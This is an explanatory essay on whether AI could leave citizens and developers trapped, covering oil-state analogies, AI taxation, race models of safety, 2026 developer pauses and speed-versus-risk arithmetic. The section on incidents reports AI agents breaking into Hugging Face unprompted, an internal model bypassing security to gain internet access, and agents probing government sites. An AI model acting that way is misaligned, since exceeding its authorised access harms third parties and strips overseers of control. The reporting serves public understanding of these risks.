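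Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the relationship between oil and democracy changed around 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then many governments took over their oil industries, after which dictatorships with oil were less likely to become democracies. If they are right, the political effect depends on who collects the money. AI profits now go mostly to private companies, as oil profits once did, so governments would gain this kind of independence from their citizens only by taxing or taking over those companies.

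Brazil offers a cleaner comparison, because its towns receive royalties from offshore oil largely according to where they lie on the coast. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels reported in 2013 that towns with more oil money recorded much higher spending, but their residents saw little improvement in housing, schools or health care. These towns held elections throughout, so voting alone did not make officials spend the money well.

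Norway is the best-known exception. It was a stable democracy with universal suffrage decades before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. It taxes oil companies heavily and saves the revenue in a public fund, which now pays for about a quarter of the government's budget. But Norway still relies on its people, who do most of the country's work and pay high taxes. So although it shows that a democracy can handle oil wealth, it doesn't show that one would last if its citizens had nothing to contribute.

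Citizens of Qatar or Kuwait are closer to the position people would have in an AI economy. Foreigners do most of the work, and the state gives citizens free health care and often a comfortable public job. The citizens are mostly well off but have little power to remove their rulers. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper on taxing AI, therefore takes the comparison too far when it claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The Gulf states suggest that rulers may provide for people whose work they do not need, at least if they have plenty of money and few citizens. The foreign workers, who cannot vote and can be sent home, get much less.

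On balance, the evidence from oil states supports a weaker premise than the argument uses. Revenue that does not come from citizens seems to help rulers stay in power, and it makes officials more wasteful. It has seldom destroyed a well-established democracy, although Venezuela was an oil-rich democracy for about 40 years before its government turned authoritarian. Even the richest oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials. If AI replaced them too, rulers would depend less on their citizens than the rulers of any oil state have.

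A state that needs its people does not always treat them well. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite on the origins of public schools, found that governments often expanded schooling after civil wars to teach children obedience. A ruler who no longer needed people's obedience might neglect them, but would also have less reason to indoctrinate them.

### Votes, pensions and shares

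In a democracy, the right to vote doesn't depend on how useful a person is. The unemployed have the same vote as surgeons, and courts protect the property of people who have never worked. Rich democracies have also been durable. Adam Przeworski and colleagues found in 2000 that no democracy with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975 had ever collapsed. An economy with AGI would be far richer than Argentina was then.

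Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes and laws work only because people carry them out. A president who ignores a lost election needs soldiers to obey and officials to go along, and many soldiers and officials have refused. An automated police force would obey whoever controls it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to rely on AI to draft and explain laws, so that elections continue but have less influence on policy. Przeworski's result cannot settle this, because every rich democracy he studied also needed its workers. It does suggest that countries with strong courts and regular elections have institutions worth defending, and that they would be wise to keep people in charge of their armies and police.

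Pensioners also keep their influence without working. About three-quarters of Americans over 65 vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of those under 25, and politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the American public pension, helped create this influence by giving older people the means and a reason to take part in politics. This is evidence against the idea that living on public money makes people powerless.

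However, pensioners live among people who work. Younger voters support pensions partly because they have parents and partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and a government that impoverished those voters would lose the taxes it depends on. If hardly anyone worked, there would be no such group to protect everyone else's income. A better parallel might be people on long-term welfare, whose benefits governments cut far more readily. Pensions are probably safer because nearly everyone expects to draw one. If nearly everyone came to live on income from AI, that income might be as hard to cut as pensions are.

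Citizens could also own the machines and live on the returns. The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025). In Kulveit and colleagues' summary, he argues that owning capital is not enough to keep power while technology is changing fast. England's landed aristocrats owned most of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began, but lost power to entrepreneurs who built new kinds of business.

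A diversified owner would do better than the aristocrats, because a fund that holds a share of every company also gains from the new ones. But people must live on their returns, while an AI-run company can reinvest all its profit. Suppose capital earns 10 per cent a year and its human owners spend 4 per cent of their wealth each year. After 30 years they are almost six times as rich, but the company is more than 17 times as large, so their wealth relative to it has fallen by two-thirds. They are disempowered only in the relative sense, and not even in that sense if they own the company too. Ownership fails completely only if the law stops protecting it, so it depends on the same courts and police as the right to vote.

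AI could also give citizens more power. It can explain a proposed law or help a tenant challenge a landlord without a lawyer. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests faster than any person could. But firms and governments will have such systems too, and usually more of them. Free legal help narrows the gap between a tenant and a landlord who already had a lawyer, but it helps little if the landlord can file 1,000 automated claims. Drago and Laine therefore want developers to spread powerful AI widely and to build tools that make workers more useful instead of replacing them.

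### How would anyone notice?

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much economic output comes from AI, how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. They would also measure how complicated laws have become and how much election results still change policy. Nobody yet collects most of these figures. The best existing data are on Claude users who let AI distort their beliefs or make their personal decisions, so they cover individuals rather than institutions.

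Some of the proposed figures would be hard to interpret. If a manager approves every recommendation from an AI system, a count of who signs would still record each decision as the manager's. A record of how often managers reject the advice, and what happens when they do, might show how much they actually decide.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an index for culture, which Sahoo considers the hardest case because a changed culture also changes what people want. The index would combine the share of popular works made by people, the share of recommendations chosen by people, how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. Each country would set its own weights, which makes the index more democratic but makes scores harder to compare between countries, because a country could raise its score by changing the weights. Sahoo has not yet measured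 the index anywhere.

Sahoo would require a review if any part of the index fell by more than a set number of points within a year. This rule could miss the gradual loss it is meant to catch. With a limit of five points, a fall of four points every year would never trigger a review, although the total would reach 40 points in a decade. He also mentions warning levels, which would need to be fixed in advance so that nobody lowers them as the index declines.

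### Taxing AI or owning it

Most governments live largely on taxes on people's work. Irwin and colleagues borrow a formula from Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that such taxes can raise. If *α* is capital's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly people respond to the tax, the limit as a share of national income is

(1 − *α*) ÷ [1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)].

Suppose *ε* is 0.5. If capital receives 40 per cent of income, taxes on work can raise at most 46 per cent of national income. If capital receives 90 per cent, the limit is below 10 per cent, less than rich countries now spend on pensions and health care.

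To fill the gap, Irwin and colleagues recommend studying a token tax. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge business customers by the token. A 10 per cent tax would add ten cents to each dollar of that bill. Cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, would count the tokens and report them to the tax office. If they could not count them directly, the office would apply a standard rate based on average use. The money would go to the countries where people use the AI, including poorer ones that have no AI companies to tax.

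The plan has a large gap if the aim is to replace taxes on wages, because it would tax only final use of AI, not AI that one business buys from another. Irwin and colleagues exempt those purchases to avoid discouraging investment. A person with a $20 subscription would then pay $2 a month in tax, while an insurer that replaced its claims staff with $1 million worth of tokens would pay no tax on them. The remedy for the layoff trap, charging firms for each task they automate, would apply to the insurer. A firm can also run a free model on its own computers, where no cloud company counts the tokens, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

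Any tax of this kind creates a political problem because, like oil revenue, it funds the government without taking money from citizens. Some development economists have proposed a remedy for oil states that would also suit AI. The government would pay the revenue to citizens in equal shares and then tax part of it back. Its budget would be the same, but each year it would have to tax voters who had already received the money. Paler's 2013 experiment in Indonesia gives this idea some support. People prompted to think about their taxes were more willing to monitor their local government than people prompted to think about windfall revenue.

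Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns widely. Alaska does something similar with oil money, paying residents a yearly dividend from a public fund. The dividend is popular, and in 1999 more than four-fifths of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. But in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Shares that people held in their own names would be harder to cut, though poor people might sell them early and be left with nothing.

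Kulveit and colleagues would add rules that keep people in charge of critical decisions and limit what AI systems may own. They regard such measures mainly as stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get round a rule the more profit it costs them, and countries without the rule may grow faster. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan. Still, broad ownership and human control of the police would be much easier to establish now, while governments depend on people's work, than once governments no longer need it.

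## Are AI developers caught by their own race and their own systems?

Countries that limit AI may fall behind countries that do not, and AI developers fear falling behind their competitors in the same way. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both warned that AI was advancing too fast, but both companies kept building more capable models. Competition is the usual explanation, but the companies have also promised to spend enormous sums on computers, and they increasingly use their own models to build the next ones.

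### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the competition. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *µ* (mu), and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

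A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any of them is, including itself. If *n* teams take equal care, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs it something in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

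*s* = *µ* ÷ (*en*), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1, both teams settle on a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, but its AI would always be safe, so its expected value would double from 0.25 to 0.5.

If only one team took full precautions, it would win just one race in eight, and its expected value would fall to 0.125. The chance of disaster would fall only from 50 to 44 per cent, because the less careful team would usually win.

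The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know. With *µ* still at 1, the formulas give:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column. Knowledge also raises it, because a team takes more risk when it knows it is weak or when it leads but sees a rival close behind. When all teams have full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. A leader that is 0.1 ahead, with an enmity of 0.5, chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

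Adding teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking. If *µ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Armstrong and his co-authors suggest lowering enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends their model with a promise by firms to share extraordinary profits, which would make losing less painful. In theory, such a promise could work very well, since halving the enmity between two uninformed teams removes the risk completely. But a company would have to believe that the winner would keep the promise.

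The model has only one race and one winner, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that skipping precautions always saves time, but OpenAI's experience in 2026 contradicts both.

### Does it help to know what rivals are doing?

Newer models differ from that of Armstrong and his co-authors on how information affects the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and a disaster would hit both. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

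The two results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once and can use information only to learn how close the race is. In a continuing contest, a firm may hold back as long as it can see its rival doing the same.

Developers' behaviour fits both models. OpenAI complained in November 2026 that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although the figures are commercially sensitive. Anthropic, by contrast, had just removed details from an outside report on how fast it was improving its models. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the details could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating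 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Rivals probably need to know how fast a company is moving and what precautions it takes, but not how it got that fast.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates three reasons for racing: developers value early rewards more than later ones, they ignore the part of the risk that falls on others, and they want to beat their rivals. Merging all the developers into one company would remove only the third reason, so that company would still have a reason to move faster than is good for everyone else.

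Being behind may also make developers less careful. This is the main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). If it also holds outside the laboratory, a leader that slows down can make itself safer and, by closing the gap, its rivals too. But if it slows so much that it falls behind, it may become less careful itself.

### Asking everyone to slow down

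Anthropic once promised to act like the careful team in the model and pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It gave up that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Since then, Anthropic has mostly asked for developers to slow down together. In June it proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely based on nuclear missile treaties. All the leading developers would have to take part and show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, doubted that the call was genuine and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

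In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI. One criticism collected by The AI Daily Brief was that the industry wanted Washington to stop work it could stop itself. In the race model, one company that stops alone achieves little, which partly answers this criticism. But the signatories came from several companies, which could in principle have agreed to stop together.

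Amodei replied to this point in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that some kinds of agreement between companies are legally difficult and need government support. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that others can trust its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
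3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that even an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to let evaluators in too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the essay, but expected research to continue and companies to hold back only their releases (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

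President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that companies can decide for themselves when to wait, without an industry-wide slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

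Trump's remark describes a race between countries, which may be harder to slow than one between companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such a race would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Officials might even accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was worse, which would count as very high enmity in the model.

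By December, Trump and several leading companies had signed a voluntary accord that recommends outside evaluators, but there was still no binding agreement. Democratic victories in the November elections had made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

### What the incidents cost their makers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents for hacking skills when a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Amodei says the economic damage was minimal and nobody was hurt, but he fears that more capable agents with the same tendencies could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents happened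 at Anthropic.

OpenAI halted much of its own work as a result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped running its leading models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each task before restarting it. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes) on the latest models it planned to release. The company said stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. New monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

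The breach also had political consequences. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into it. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but that investigation may have had other causes, since Axios says it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

The breach shows that an unfinished AI system can do harm before any developer has won the race, and that weak precautions can cause delays. If developers expect more such delays, they have a selfish reason to be careful, and the race is less dangerous than the model implies. But this incentive works only when an incident is small enough to learn from and the company that caused it bears most of the harm.

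### Pauses that nobody else joined

OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Around the same time, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were good first steps, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of separate decisions to slow down.

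In September OpenAI paused again, this time halting training and testing of most of its most capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* says that an internal model had bypassed security measures and gained internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to a different problem, agents that had probed government websites. At the end of the month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its main model, because in tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

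OpenAI later said that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", but the pause was too short to take the company out of the race. By late November, OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (thezvi, in *AI #196*), so customers who missed the October model waited less than two months for its successor.

Anthropic's delay, by contrast, did not follow an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions). Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which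 would make up for some of the lost time (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)).

Outsiders cannot check this delay. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when the delayed work is ready. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new Claude models on 22 September and 9 November. The article accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had already told investors so in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

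These pauses refute the strongest version of the trap, in which no developer can ever slow down alone. They do not refute the race model, because in the version where everyone knows how the others are doing, a leader can put as much into safety as its lead allows. OpenAI and Anthropic are the two leaders, and their pauses lasted weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By his account, Anthropic also gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic's February policy makes a pause depend on having a significant lead, which is nearly the same rule as in the race model.

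A developer that stayed paused after a rival overtook it would be much better evidence against the trap. Anthropic could provide such evidence in January by staying paused if its safeguards are not ready and a competitor is ahead.

### Infeasible or undesirable?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. Only the first describes a trap. If the other two are right, Anthropic would want to continue even if every rival agreed to stop, so competition does not trap it. He also says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

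In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would notice if he were wrong. He also asks Amodei to say directly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer matters for policy because a treaty would help a company that wants to stop but cannot do so alone, while it would be an unwelcome restriction on a company that wants to continue.

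Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in one respect when they wrote on 30 November that their company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and developers would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI wants common standards so that companies that take more time do not lose to faster ones, which is the problem the race model describes.

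Amodei also argues that competition can make AI safer, in what he calls a "race to the top". When people choose a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI, for example, promised to admit evaluators soon after Anthropic made the same promise.

But companies can copy each other's promises more easily than they can keep them. According to thezvi, neither company is giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Amodei concedes that leading gives a company more influence on others but also speeds up the whole field.

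### Bills that continue during a pause

The developers have promised to buy far more computing than they can pay for from today's revenue. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, estimates that Anthropic has committed $895 billion and has yearly revenue of $81 billion at the current rate, while OpenAI has committed $750 billion and has yearly revenue of about $70 billion. If each company spread its payments evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year and OpenAI $75 billion, before paying any staff. The real timetables will differ, but both companies clearly need to keep growing.

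OpenAI has also expected years of spending much more than it earns. In September 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI forecast burning about $115 billion in cash through 2029. That forecast is now old, and the company's revenue and plans have grown since. But a company that burns cash depends on investors, who have usually paid for the prospect of growth.

A short pause in training need not cost much, because the computers can answer paying customers' questions instead. A long pause is more expensive because customers may leave for better models. Suppose a developer with revenue of $70 billion plans to double it in a year. If a pause delays all its growth by six weeks, revenue at the end of that year will be about $11 billion below the planned $140 billion. If the pause lasts the whole year, the shortfall will be $70 billion, nearly as much as OpenAI's yearly bill in the example above.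 This assumes that no existing customers leave.

Anthropic now also has public shareholders. Before its listing in November, it warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Yet its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The rise is hard to interpret, because the shares had fallen the week before and index funds had to buy them that day. It at least suggests that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss.

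Money therefore limits how long developers can pause more than whether they can pause. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its listing, which gives it some room, but that is less than a tenth of what it has promised to spend on computing. Companies can sometimes renegotiate such contracts or sell spare computing, but this would be much harder if all the developers slowed down at once, because few buyers would be left. An agreement to slow down would solve the problem of competition but could make developers' financial problems worse.

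### Models that build their successors

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. People may still have decided what the code should do and checked it. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies.

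In September the company published a second figure, reporting that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This counts work that Anthropic labels AL4, where Claude leads and people supervise. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the research.

Neither figure shows how dependent the company is. Claude could write 80 per cent of the code at two companies that depend on it to different degrees. At the first, people write as much code as they did before Claude, and Claude writes four times that amount on top. If this company lost Claude, its output would return to its earlier level. At the second, total output is the same as before Claude, but people write only a fifth of it. If this company lost Claude, its output would drop to a fifth of its earlier level until its engineers took the work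 back, and some of them might be out of practice.

The figures also do not show how much Claude speeds up the work. Anthropic had assessed its own pace and found no sustained doubling, although METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). McCandlish says it is hard to tell exactly how much of the speed comes from AI. METR also concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model, so Anthropic still needs researchers who could work without it.

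Developers are starting to rely on AI for safety as well. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Its new monitoring already uses automated investigators to examine what agents have done, and people step in when an alert looks serious. A developer that switched off its models because it no longer trusted them would also lose many of its defenses. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in August. It prioritized moving its safety research onto the newly secured systems, which suggests that the halt had interrupted that research too.

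In a small experiment in holding back, Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety research is exempt, and techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

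The length of the wait makes a large difference. If a company finishes such a model every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of this research for about a sixth of the time. With a 90-day wait, the company would always be using the previous model to build the next. That would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build a better one, but the company would still be as dependent on AI, because its researchers would have the older model to work with.

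## Does faster progress make a trap more likely?

Faster progress gives people less time to notice a mistake and turn back, but it can also shorten the time they spend exposed to danger. A rule that made developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in research would slow progress without necessarily limiting how advanced AI eventually becomes. That might satisfy someone who thinks people could live well in an AI-dominated economy if they had time to prepare, but not someone who thinks such an economy would leave people powerless whether it arrived in 2035 or 2060.

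### The time left to turn back

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can easily change a technology, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can cheaply correct later, and did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

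Acceleration changes the interval between learning about a technology's harm and losing the chance to act. Suppose firms become locked into a technology ten years after they start to adopt it. The harm takes four years to show and the government takes another three to respond, which leaves three years to spare. If adoption goes twice as fast, lock-in comes after five years. If the harm still takes four years to show and the response still takes three, the government acts two years too late. This is Wiener's worry about slow control of fast machines. But if faster adoption also reveals the harm in two years, the government acts just in time.

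Which case applies depends on the harm. A fault in a popular program can show up within hours because millions of people use it. A shortage of skilled staff may appear only when the last people trained without AI retire, however quickly the software improves.

Fast progress can also weaken lock-in to a single supplier, because a firm that expects a better model every few months has less reason to commit to one. However, switching suppliers does not make the firm less dependent on AI.

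### How fast is AI moving?

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by almost four each year, and the second by 17. Later estimates are slower. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months for an 80 per cent success rate, or about sevenfold growth a year.

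METR's test has nearly run out of difficult tasks. In May, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the test could not measure longer horizons reliably.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score, the Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Epoch, the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen by a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year, so on this index progress sped up once and has not clearly sped up again.

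Neither measure tracks how quickly firms lay people off or hand decisions to AI. A one-point rise on Epoch's index also doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in danger. A ten-point rise might be harmless in one range, but in another it might be enough for a model to break into other companies' computers.

### When speed lowers the risk and when it raises it

An illustration with invented numbers shows why people who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about speed. Suppose progress has to cross a dangerous stretch that takes one year at normal speed, *v* = 1. The hazard, meaning the chance per year of a disaster that has not yet happened, is

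0.1 × *v*^*b*.

The exponent *b* measures how strongly speed raises the danger. Going twice as fast halves the time spent in the stretch, so the total risk is

1 − exp(−0.1 × *v*^(*b* − 1)).

| | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0 | 18.1% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| *b* = 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| *b* = 2 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18.1% |

If *b* is 0, the danger depends on how long the stretch lasts, as with a stockpile of nuclear weapons that might go off by accident, so getting through quickly reduces it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this state risk. If *b* is 1, each step forward carries the same danger at any speed, which he calls step risk. If *b* is 2, going faster makes each step more dangerous, perhaps because developers skip tests or one accident interferes with the response to another.

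Real dangers probably combine a constant hazard with one that rises with speed. If the total hazard at speed v is 0.09 + 0.01v², where normal speed is 1, tripling the speed lowers the total risk from 9.5 per cent to 5.8 per cent, but going at nine times normal speed brings it back to 9.5 per cent. If the two coefficients are swapped, the safest speed is a third of normal. In both cases the safest speed is above zero, because anyone who stops partway through the stretch stays in danger for ever.

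Nobody has measured *b* for AI, though incident records could help estimate it. If developers released models faster, an unchanged number of serious incidents per year would suggest a low *b*, while a rise in incidents per release would suggest a *b* above 1. But developers have only recently begun to disclose such incidents, and more capable models can do more damage regardless of how fast they are released.

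### The argument that growth makes the world safer

The best-known model favoring faster progress comes from *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund. They study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. A trap for all of humanity could count as the second kind if it left people badly off and nobody could ever undo it.

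They start with pure state risk, where the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Stopping technological progress then eventually ends in catastrophe, because even a small yearly hazard adds up. At 0.1 per cent a year, civilization has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 5,000. It can survive indefinitely only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and faster progress makes that happen sooner.

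Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard can eventually fall even if new technology keeps adding dangers, because safety is a luxury and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for it. In their main example, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard if nothing else changes, while halving the share of potential income that people consume cuts the hazard to a quarter. So if a society becomes twice as productive and consumes no more than before, its hazard halves. The hazard first rises and then falls as the society gets richer, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve after Simon Kuznets, who suggested it for inequality.

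In a simulation that begins with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year today, civilization has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain favours acceleration, but it is so small that the jump would not be worth making if it caused even a 2 per cent chance of disaster.

When Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn to risk from development itself, their result matches the table. With no safety policy, acceleration lowers total risk if *b* is below 1, makes no difference if it is 1, and raises it if it is above 1. Good policy moves this dividing line. Once a society has begun to pay for safety, the line becomes

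1 + *β* ÷ (*γ* − 1),

where *β* (beta) measures how strongly sacrifices reduce the hazard and *γ* (gamma), which must be above 1 here, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If *β* is 2 and *γ* is 1.5, the line is at 5, so faster progress would lower the risk even with a *b* of 2, provided that society can afford enough safety to survive at all.

Whether faster progress makes a trap more likely depends on whether safety measures can cover many dangers at once. Testing sewage for new viruses costs the same whether it protects people against one risky experiment or ten, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI safety includes both kinds of measure. Several developers can use the same published method for detecting deception, but each must secure its own computers.

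The result also holds only if every relevant technology speeds up together, which may not be true of AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies improve only as years pass. Under one set of numbers that fits this example, civilization has a 14 per cent chance of survival if dangerous technology grows slowly, and no chance if it grows fast. Courts, elections and schools mostly follow fixed schedules, so a burst of progress in AI could resemble this example more than it resembles general economic growth.

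Finally, someone has to choose the safety policy well. In the model, a single planner does this, but a commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of a 2019 draft, points out that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. They also say their work is not an argument against regulation, because in their model growth makes the world safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

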